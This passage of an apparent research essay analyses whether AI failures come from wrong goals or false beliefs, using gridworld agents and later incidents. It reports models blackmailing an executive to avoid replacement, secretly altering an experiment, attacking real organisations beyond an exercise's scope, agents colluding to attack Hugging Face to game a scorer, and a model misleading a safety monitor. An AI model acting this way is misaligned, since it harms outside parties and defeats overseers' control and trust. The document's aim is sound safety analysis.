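*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game called Monster Gridworld, played on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each monster attack. A shield absorbs one attack and destroys the monster. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them.

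The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but this agent kept collecting shields afterwards and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

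The agent can see the whole grid, so it can't suppose that a monster is hiding somewhere. It could only expect new ones to arrive. Let *q* be the chance that another monster comes, and *h* the number of points it would take from an agent without a shield. A shield is then worth *q* × *h* and an apple 1, so the agent should prefer a shield to an equally close apple when

*q* > 1 / *h*

In one of the published episodes, an agent without a shield lost four points in three steps. If a new monster would also cost about four points, a 25% chance of one arriving would be enough to justify collecting a shield. An agent that has almost never seen a grid without monsters could reasonably expect that chance.

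On the goal reading, the agent learned to value shields whether or not there are monsters. The researchers argue that training contained the information needed to avoid this, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But shields reliably saved it from losing points. In the test it also collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between that of an agent that always prefers shields and one that wants them only when monsters are present. Either a weak preference for shields or a modest expectation that new monsters will appear would produce this mixture.

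The evidence doesn't favour either explanation, but the game's limit of ten shields allows a test. An agent preparing for monsters has no use for an eleventh shield, however many monsters it expects. If it kept going after shields while holding ten, its expectations about monsters could not be the reason. The researcher would first have to let the agent learn about the limit, since it would rarely collect ten shields in 25 steps.

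### The last tree

In Tree Gridworld, from the same paper, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it fells on a 10-by-10 grid that holds up to ten trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing. With *n* trees left, the probability of a new one at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11

with a minimum of one in a million. This gives about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five and 9% with one. Felling the last tree therefore raises the average wait for a new one from about 12 steps to a million.

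The agent learned continually in a world that never restarted. At first it moved at random, and the grid usually held ten trees. As it got better at felling trees, its reward rose, until it cleared the grid in most of the 256 copies of the world that the researchers ran. It then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and later kept six to nine standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

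On the goal reading, the agent had learned to cut down trees as fast as possible. On the belief reading, it wanted long-run reward but expected trees to keep growing back as they always had. That expectation was reasonable, because the agent had been too unskilled to thin out the trees and so had never seen what happened when few were left.

Impatience could also explain why the agent cleared the grid. Suppose the agent gives a reward one step later γ times the weight of a reward now. Felling the last tree brings 1 point and then practically nothing. Always leaving one tree and felling only new growth brings about 0.087 points per step, worth 0.087 × γ / (1 − γ) in total. Leaving the tree is better only if γ is above about 0.92. With a γ of 0.9, an agent could know exactly how trees grow and still fell the last one. But the real agent later learned restraint under the same training, so the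 training objective can't have favoured clearing the grid.

A false expectation about regrowth is slightly more likely than a wrong goal, because the agent's mistake was about the consequences of its actions, though confidence in this is low. The agent's later restraint doesn't help decide between them, since continued training could have changed its expectations or its preferences. A better test would be to take a copy of the agent from just before the trees ran out and train it only to predict regrowth, using records of grids with few trees. If the copy then spared the last trees without any reward for it, the belief reading would be right. Otherwise the test would be inconclusive, as with the similar test for CoinRun.

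### "What's 6?"

The next example from *Goal Misgeneralization* involves no further training. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for both values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving the answer, 8.

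The paper describes the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. A mistaken belief that 6 was the name of an unknown explains the behaviour poorly, because Gopher should then have asked about the 2 as well. When given −1 + *g*, it asked only for *g*, not for −1.

A more plausible false belief is about the conversation, namely that the computer's first reply will be a question, as it is in all ten examples. Someone who began by treating every rate of such questions as equally likely would now put the chance of another at 11/12, or about 92%. That expectation fits the examples but is wrong for 6 + 2. Gopher wasn't just copying the sequence of replies, though, because with one unknown it correctly gave the answer in its second reply, where every example has another question.

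According to the prompt's introduction, there might be no unknowns, and the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. Gopher therefore had the right information but didn't act on it, perhaps because the ten examples influenced it more than the one sentence did. A mistaken expectation about the task seems likelier than a desire to ask questions, but a fixed response to the format is also possible, and confidence in this explanation is low. A researcher could test it by adding a sentence just before the expression to state that the expression contains no unknowns and needs no question. If Gopher then answered at once, it had misjudged what the task required.

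### Following the wrong guide

In the paper's main example, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot sometimes visits the spheres in the right order and then disappears at a random moment. The agent learns to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot has gone.

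The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It observes its recent rewards, so it had evidence of every mistake. Another team had built the agent to study how agents learn from one another, not to fail in this way.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes the agent's goal as imitating a demonstration. On the belief reading, the agent wants the reward but trusts its guide too much, because every guide it met before was right. But a person who trusted too readily would stop following after enough losses, and the agent kept following even though it could see its losses.

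An ordinary strong prior can't explain why the agent keeps following its guide. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that its guide is an expert, and expects an expert to go wrong 1% of the time and an anti-expert every time. Each wrong sphere multiplies the odds of an anti-expert by 100, so after two, the odds are 10 to 1 that the guide is an anti-expert. The agent would keep following only if it was practically certain of its guide or didn't use its rewards to judge it. Training could easily have produced either kind of agent, since the guides were always right and checking them never increased the reward.

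When the expert bot disappears, the agent keeps visiting the spheres instead of looking for another guide, so it doesn't follow just to stay near another agent. An agent that uses guides to find reward would do this, but so would one that simply repeats whatever it last saw. The network was also trained to predict where the bot was, which made information about the bot useful without rewarding the agent for following it.

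Excessive trust is somewhat more likely than a wrong goal, and this is the most convincing case of an outdated prior among the published examples, though confidence is only moderate. A researcher could test this by letting the agent find the correct order from its own rewards before introducing the anti-expert. Keeping to the rewarded order would mean the agent had been relying on guides for information, while leaving it to follow the anti-expert would mean that following had become a goal or a habit.

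### InstructGPT

The last example may not be goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it learned to give informative answers even when they would do harm, because its training contained mostly innocent questions.

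A false belief that the question was innocent is an unlikely explanation, because the answer discusses how to avoid detection. The model could instead have been wrong about what its trainers wanted, but there is no good evidence of that. The people who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred harmful answers to unhelpful ones. The reward would then have been wrong, and the model would have learned what it was rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, so *Goal Misgeneralization* lists this case only as a possible example.

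### Which examples remain undecided

The evidence is most evenly balanced for Monster Gridworld. Keys and Chests, Tree Gridworld and the arithmetic example are also ambiguous, although the evidence leans one way in each. Nobody can diagnose InstructGPT without knowing what its training rewarded, or the case of the gem and the line until the designers say which object they meant.

| Example | Most likely explanation | Confidence | What would decide it |
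|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Fixed tendency to move right | Moderate | Put a visible or invisible coin beside a copy of the end wall, up a side branch |
| Cheese in the corner | Wrong goal or habit | Moderate | Penalise taking cheese near the start, then see whether the mouse still goes to the corner |
| Gem or line | Response to a colour channel | Fairly high in small mazes | No experiment: the designers must say what they intended |
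| Keys and Chests | Keys valued for themselves, or a habit | Low | Penalise opening chests, then see whether the agent still collects keys |
| Monster Gridworld | Undecided | – | Give the agent ten shields and see whether it goes for an eleventh |
| Tree Gridworld | False expectation about regrowth | Low | Train a copy only to predict regrowth and see whether it spares the last trees |
| "What's 6?" | False expectation about the task | Low | State just before the expression that it needs no question |
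| Anti-expert | Excessive trust in guides | Moderate | Let the agent learn the order alone before the anti-expert arrives |
| InstructGPT | Undecided, and the reward may have been wrong | – | Check how raters ranked answers to harmful questions |

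## Language-model agents that misjudge their situation

A language model can write down what it believes about its situation before it acts, which none of the game-playing agents could do. Many models also produce a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning that their developers can read. This text gives researchers more evidence of a false belief, but it can also mislead them. A model may write "this is only a test" without the sentence affecting what it does next, or as an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

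In recent cases, the agent's belief about whether its situation was real mattered most. Developers test models in invented companies and on sealed networks before releasing them to work for real people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model can mistake a test for real use or real use for a test. The second mistake is more dangerous, because an attack that harms nobody in a test can do real damage outside it.

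### Blackmail in tests that the model called real

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave models control of the email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers arranged the details so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of runs, and in 96% when it also had instructions to pursue a goal that the invented company was abandoning.

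The researchers then told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real deployment, and asked it to work out which before continuing. They ran this version 500 times.

| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | – |

The blackmail rates correspond to about 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324. If the model had been using "it's only a test" as an excuse, it should have blackmailed more often after concluding that it was in a test, but it did so far less often. The figures fit an agent that wants to avoid replacement, since it gains nothing by blackmailing an invented executive. They also fit an agent that wants to look good, since it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test.

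They also don't show that the belief caused the difference. In a randomised experiment, the researchers would choose at random which runs took the scenario to be real, so that the two groups were otherwise alike. Here, the model's own conclusion determined each run's group. Perhaps in some runs the model became absorbed in its role, and so both accepted the story and fought to keep its job, while in others it noticed that the scenario was contrived. That could produce the same two percentages even if changing the conclusion alone would not have changed the model's behaviour. A model already heading for blackmail might also have been more likely to call the situation real. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so some runs may be in the wrong group.

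The researchers did control whether the model received the question, and that seems to have made a large difference. Even if every undecided run had ended in blackmail, the blackmail rate with the question would have been just under 30%, compared with 86% or 96% without it. But besides changing a belief, the question also made the model stop and think, and suggested that someone might be testing it.

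A later comparison found almost no difference between runs where the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested and runs where it didn't. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a role in an invented research project that included an experiment it objected to. It secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs: 7 of the 12 where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to reveal a moderate effect, and the suspicion again arose on its own instead of being randomly assigned.

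### Exercises that were not sealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that made the more dangerous mistake. In each case, the model's task was to break into an invented company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration, unknown to both Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises, gave them internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

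The statement about internet access had the same effect as an outdated prior. It was normally true of such exercises but false in these. The three models responded differently to signs that it was false:

| Model | What it took its targets to be | Did it notice contrary evidence? | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Yes, it recognised that the company was real | No |
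| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Briefly, then it explained the evidence away | No, the session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Parts of a replica of the internet, set up for other competitors | Yes, it investigated but decided the internet was a replica | Yes, after it recognised a real company |

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had a false belief, but arguably a reasonable one. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

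In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this. It conceded that the models' statements about their beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what they actually believed. It now attributed their behaviour partly to *biased reasoning*, in which they interpreted evidence in favour of continuing, and partly to *recklessness*, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. It also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it had not yet studied as closely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

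Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack it, because the company shared a name with the invented one and was reachable from the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which is good evidence that a false belief contributed. But the model almost never questioned its assumption, although a mistake would have harmed people outside the exercise.

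### Changing the evidence

The September assessment includes the kind of experiment that the 2025 comparison lacked. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. They decided which evidence each run received, which ruled out self-selection.

One test began at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package in a public repository. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the whole problem, the model should have taken such actions less often once it had this evidence.

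The 88% is a share of runs, not a probability that the model assigned, and it includes runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real but probably wasn't. The researchers therefore also tried a line saying outright that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's belief that the system was real did affect its actions, but only when it was nearly certain.

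A reminder of which systems were within the task's scope had a similar effect. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder. The outside world did not change during those three turns, so part of the failure looks like a tendency to continue whatever the model was already doing.

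Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results the model had received during the incident. The copies judged that 79% of them likely came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence of bias. But the copies saw each result without the preceding context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should read an ambiguous result differently from someone with no expectations.

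A reasonable prior can't explain the whole gap, though, because small pieces of evidence add up. If the model started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each suggestive result was only 10% more likely on the real internet, the odds would be even after 73 such results. The run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. This calculation assumes that the results are independent, which isn't entirely true, since a replica good enough to imitate one website would probably imitate the next one too. Even so, the model should have become less confident that it was in a simulation. When the researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged the possibility soon after it chose its plan, but only about 15% did so by action 250.

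The internal research model's behavior fits the belief explanation better. The model spent roughly 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong conclusion. It abandoned the attack in every run when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in no run when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

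In July, Anthropic counted this model's decision to stop in its favour. The September experiments suggested that the decision was partly luck. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. But if its decisions were strongly correlated from one block to the next, it might have carried on indefinitely.

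Newer models are hard to test for the same fault. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as an actual simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the results can't show what they would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

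### A false belief and too little care

A hunter who fires at a rustling bush may sincerely believe a deer is behind it. If he hits a walker, his belief was false, but someone who cared more about walkers would have looked first. An agent can likewise have a false belief and care too little about checking whether it is true.

Suppose completing a task is worth 1 to an agent, and harming a real organisation is as bad as losing *H*. The agent thinks there is a probability *q* that its target is real, and it can settle the question with a check that costs *k*. Its options are worth:

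- attacking at once: 1 − *q* × *H*
- checking first, and attacking only if the target is simulated: (1 − *q*) − *k*

Checking is better when

*q* × (*H* − 1) > *k*

Let *k* be 0.1. An agent that sees a 5% chance that the target is real should check when *H* is above 3. An agent that puts the chance at 0.1% should check only when *H* is above 101. An agent that doesn't check may therefore be nearly certain that the target isn't real, or nearly indifferent to the harm, and its failure to check doesn't show which.

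Researchers once asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. At 5%, an agent that attacks without checking must count the harm as at most three times as bad as failing the task. At 1%, the limit rises to eleven times. Lowering the probability therefore makes the same action look more considerate, even without new evidence. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was going ahead, in 56% of cases it retreated to certainty that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or reduced what it was doing.

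The goal of finishing the task may thus have helped produce the false belief, and the research model's behavior gives some support for this. When its instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of losing its original target. Without that option, it kept going and concluded that the real internet was a replica containing new targets. The option may have changed the model's beliefs as well as its incentives, because it also implied that an exercise could break. But when researchers showed the model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone and always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

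Mixed cases reveal a weakness in the amended definition of goal misgeneralisation, which depends on what an agent would do if it kept its goal and had correct beliefs. Mythos 5 mostly stopped once it was told unambiguously that the internet was real, so under this definition its failure would mostly count as the result of a false belief. But an agent that knows all the facts never has to decide how much risk to impose on other people. Anyone applying the definition should therefore also consider what the agent would do under reasonable uncertainty. For instance, an agent with the intended goal would check or stop if it thought there was a 10% chance that its target was real.

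A model that fails to recognise a harm once may still be able to recognise it. Lynch and colleagues describe a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading figure. In another run of the same scenario, the model saw that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. The necessary knowledge was available to the model in both runs, so ignorance can't explain the first, though inattention might.

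### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with access to more than a thousand transcripts.

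OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it pass them anyway.

These agents also had a false belief about the scorer. They could already produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. But they knew that their target, Hugging Face, lay outside their task and that attacking it was unethical. More than 90% of those active on their message board during the attack quickly joined in. Activity fell mainly because many runs ended and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

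If the agents had known the truth about the scorer beforehand, they would probably have submitted the answers they had, with no reason to attack anyone. Correcting their belief might have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have cheated. Assuming OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks or report that they couldn't, their main fault was a wrong goal, and the false belief determined which harmful plan they chose. Nobody has tested this by changing what the agents believed.

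It is less clear whether to call this goal misgeneralisation, because the training reward may have been wrong, as with InstructGPT. The agents may also have had goals other than passing their own tasks. Some risked failing in order to gather information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. However, several of these volunteers believed that their own runs could no longer succeed, so they had little to lose.

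### What the instruments measure

At Hugging Face, the agents' stated reasoning gave the correct diagnosis, as far as anyone can tell, because they openly described what they were doing and why. Stated reasoning was much less reliable for Mythos 5. The model's answers changed with the wording of the question: it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Its reasoning also misled a new monitor that Anthropic was testing, which reads a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated.

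Probes of a model's internal activity avoid relying on what it says. A *belief probe* is meant to show whether the model treats a statement as true. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four requirements for calling what a probe finds a belief:

- *accuracy*: it should generally match the truth on matters that the model is in a position to know about;
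- *coherence*: it should fit together logically, so that the model doesn't treat both a statement and its negation as true;
- *uniformity*: it should work in the same way across different subjects;
- *use*: the model should rely on it in deciding what to output.

The requirement of use matters most for diagnosis, because information that doesn't affect the agent's choices can't explain its failure. The requirement of accuracy is harder to apply, because the researcher is looking for a false belief. The researcher could first confirm that the probe is accurate on ordinary questions, such as whether a well-known website exists, and then apply it to the disputed question.

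Anthropic used a related tool that turns a model's internal activity into a short description in plain language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, but the tool's descriptions for 44 of them indicated that the environment was real. This might reveal doubts that the model didn't express, but Anthropic treats it as weak evidence because the tool can invent details. Also, a description of the model building a justification for continuing could reflect a hidden motive or just summarise the argument that the model is writing. As with the Sokoban agent's plans, a researcher would have to alter the representation to find out whether the model used it.

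Researchers can also create a belief by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model a little further. Stewart Slocum and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not* (2025), trained models on artificial documents that treated an invented fact as true. They tested how deeply the models believed it by checking whether the models applied it to distantly related questions, whether they kept to it when challenged, and whether probes found it represented like facts the models already knew. The invented facts often passed these tests. Stating a fact in the prompt or editing a small part of the network did not produce belief this deep. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The models gave up these claims more easily and represented them differently from facts they already knew.

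This method could turn the test-or-real comparison into a controlled experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that a certain kind of exercise runs on the live internet, and another on documents saying that it is always sealed. If both beliefs passed the tests of depth and the first copy still attacked, a mistaken belief that the network was sealed could not explain the attack. The documents would have to omit any opinion about attacking real systems, because that might also change the model's goals.

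### Why feedback cannot guarantee an honest answer

Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method can guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly if the feedback depends only on behaviour. A developer therefore can't be sure of avoiding these problems through such training. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it has observed, so a mistaken agent can be honest without being truthful.

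In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. Suppose all the training code is simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. An honest and capable agent then gets full marks. So does an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that predicts what the engineer will think and answers accordingly. The two disagree only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent calls this code faulty, and the simulator calls it correct.

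The theorem generalises this. It assumes that:

- the evaluator rewards the answer that she herself thinks most likely;
- she makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but would make some elsewhere;
- training is equally ready to produce any agent that does as well as possible on the training distributions.

Training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The result is worse if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, because an agent must then reproduce those mistakes to earn the highest reward, which makes it a simulator.

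Like the lemma on goal misgeneralisation, the theorem shows only what is possible, and nobody knows whether real training methods tend to favour honesty. The theorem does not cover methods that also use a model's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, honesty would be harder to define and might be harder to achieve.

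The misconfigured exercises are the kind of case where the difference would show. Suppose developers had trained a model to answer whether its targets were real, using only exercises they knew were sealed. "Simulated" would have been the right answer every time. When the internet was accidentally left open, the developers still believed the exercise was sealed, so an evaluation simulator would have answered "simulated" whatever it had concluded from the evidence. An honest but mistaken model would have given the same answer, so a tester who knew the network was live could tell that the answer was false, but not whether the model believed it. Mythos 5 was more candid in private notes, as one might expect from a model that adapts its answers to its readers, but the increase was modest, and describing a note as private may have encouraged it to speculate.

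## Choosing the correction

A developer who isn't certain why an agent failed still has to decide how to respond. The table compares how six remedies usually affect the three kinds of fault.

| Remedy | Outdated belief | Wrong goal | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent the facts | Corrects it, if the agent accepts the facts and can use them | Leaves it alone, or helps the agent pursue it | Little effect, unless the agent stops to think |
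| Give it safe experience with full feedback | Corrects it, slowly if the prior is strong | Usually leaves it alone | May replace it through practice |
| Improve its world model | Corrects it | Can make the results worse | No effect if the habit bypasses the model |
| Add training cases in which the two goals diverge | Corrects it | Corrects it, if the reward is right in those cases | Replaces it with a response that fits the new cases |
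| Change the reward | May hide it or add a wrong goal | Can correct it, but the old goal may persist | Changes it with enough training |
| Have the agent ask for help | Limits the harm, if the agent has doubts | Limits the harm, if the agent asks and follows the advice | Limits the harm, if the agent asks before it acts |

### Facts and safe experience

Telling the agent the facts is usually the easiest remedy. It is enough for Person A, who refuses to deal with strangers only because she thinks 30% of them are honest, but it doesn't help with Person B, who already knows the true rate. However, someone with a strong prior may not believe a statistic, and Person A gets little evidence from her own experience because she avoids dealing with strangers.

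Insurance could give her that evidence safely. Suppose the town refunds 60% of any loss to a dishonest stranger. Her possible loss falls from 1 to 0.4, and her threshold from 0.5 to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. She will now trust strangers even though she still believes only 30% are honest, and she will learn from each dealing. If her prior has the weight of ten strangers, she will need about seven dealings, with strangers proving honest at the true rate, before she would keep trusting them without insurance. It would also help to show her how the dealings she declined would have turned out, as Fetchenhauer and Dunning did with some of their participants.

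Person B would refuse even if the town refunded the whole loss, because she would still feel betrayed (0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2).

For an AI agent, safe experience means practice in a simulation or an isolated test environment. It helps only if the agent can learn while it acts and remember what it learned. A feedforward policy can't do either, so its developers would have to train it further.

### A better world model

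Better predictions usually make a planning agent more competent, but as Ngo and colleagues warn, they can also make it better at reaching the wrong goal if its reward model is biased. The flight-booking assistant illustrates both effects. Alice's true weight for a night flight is −3. Suppose the assistant is choosing between a day flight and a night flight that are otherwise identical, and its timetable is right only half the time about which is which. Whatever weight it has learned, it books the night flight half the time, so Alice's average loss is 1.5. With a perfect timetable, an assistant with the true weight always books the day flight, which reduces her loss to zero, but one that has learned a weight of +2 always books the night flight, which doubles her loss to 3.

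Correcting a false belief can make an agent with a wrong goal more or less harmful, depending on whether the belief was limiting the harm or adding to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have left it alone if they had understood the scorer, although they would still have cheated.

Some corrections address one kind of false belief, such as an agent's belief that it can reach an impossible target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a separate component for planning agents that set their own targets. The component learns to reject impossible targets, and it significantly improved several kinds of agent. It does not check whether the designers would want the agent to reach the remaining targets.

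### Training cases that separate the goals

Designers can also add training cases in which the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with varying shares of levels that had a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of levels had one, the agents were much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. The incentive at 2% was small, since a coin is worth 10 points and an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 0.2 points per training level on average.

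The extra cases need not cover every situation the agent will meet. In the CoinRun experiments from *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. Variety helped far more slowly in Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze, so designers can't assume that a little variety will be enough.

In Monster Gridworld, longer training episodes exposed the agent to more varied situations. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered grids with no monsters left, and in 200-step tests it behaved almost identically to an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

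These successes don't show what was wrong with the agents that failed. In Monster Gridworld, an agent could have learned from the longer episodes that shields have no value of their own, or that destroyed monsters don't come back. The success with randomly placed coins is ambiguous in the same way. To find out which fault was present, a developer should save a copy of the agent before retraining and test the copy.

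The experiments also compared agents that had trained on different levels, so they are better evidence about how to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal than about how to correct one that already has. Such an agent may need more than 2% of its training levels to be varied before it unlearns the goal.

Finally, designers have to think of the right cases to include in training. The team behind the agent that followed the anti-expert suggested training with a wider range of partners. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that many other conditions, such as cheap clean water or the absence of a major world war, stay fixed throughout training, and nobody can vary them all.

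### Letting an adversary choose the levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines a way to find useful cases automatically. An agent's *regret* on a level is the highest expected score any policy could achieve there minus the agent's own expected score. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when the cheese is elsewhere. *Minimax-regret* training trains the agent against an adversary that looks for levels with high regret, so the adversary should keep moving the cheese until the mouse follows it.

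The paper compares this with ordinary training, which maximises the average score on a fixed mixture of levels. Let α again be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, meaning that the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average is at most α below the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training can therefore end with an agent that still pursues the proxy, as when α is 0.02 and ε is 0.05.

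By the second theorem, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimax value scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy then has zero regret on every level, so the minimax value is zero and the agent's regret is at most ε on any level the adversary picks. If the agent can't see everything relevant, such as how honest the people are in a town it has just reached, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

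Actual training methods only approximate this ideal. The researchers tested them on three maze tasks:

- Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests, as it did with cheese in the corner. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.
- With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%.
- The most advanced method, which edits levels to make new ones and used exact calculations of regret, coped with every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

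Exact regret is rarely available, so the researchers also estimated the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score there so far. This failed in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so the estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked small. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

The approach also assumes that the reward is right on the distinguishing levels. This is a strong assumption, because these levels are often unusual cases the designers didn't have in mind when they wrote the reward. Like other varied training, minimax-regret training penalises bad results whether they come from a false belief or a wrong goal.

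### Changing the reward

In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward was correct by definition, so rewriting it risks making it wrong. Changing the reward makes more sense when the designers want something new, or when the agent has learned its reward from people and applies it badly in unfamiliar situations. *GIFT* (2026) addresses the second case in robots by trying to tie the learned reward to a person's high-level intent instead of to features that happened to accompany success in training.

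Retraining with a new reward may also leave the old goal in place, as it did for the maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. An agent retrained to find rings could still prefer crosses because it encountered none during retraining.

The obvious precaution is to put unrewarded crosses in the new mazes. In those mazes, the agent loses 0.1 reward per step and gains 1 for finding the ring, so a ten-step detour to a cross would cancel that gain.

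Sometimes the correction requires very little new information about the reward. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent keep learning, without rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved. Their algorithm compared these levels with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and worked with two possible reward functions. One extra bit of information determined which one to follow. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. The extra bit is a fact about what the designers want, so the remedy works partly by giving the agent information, even though the original failure looked like a wrong goal.

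### Punishing a false belief

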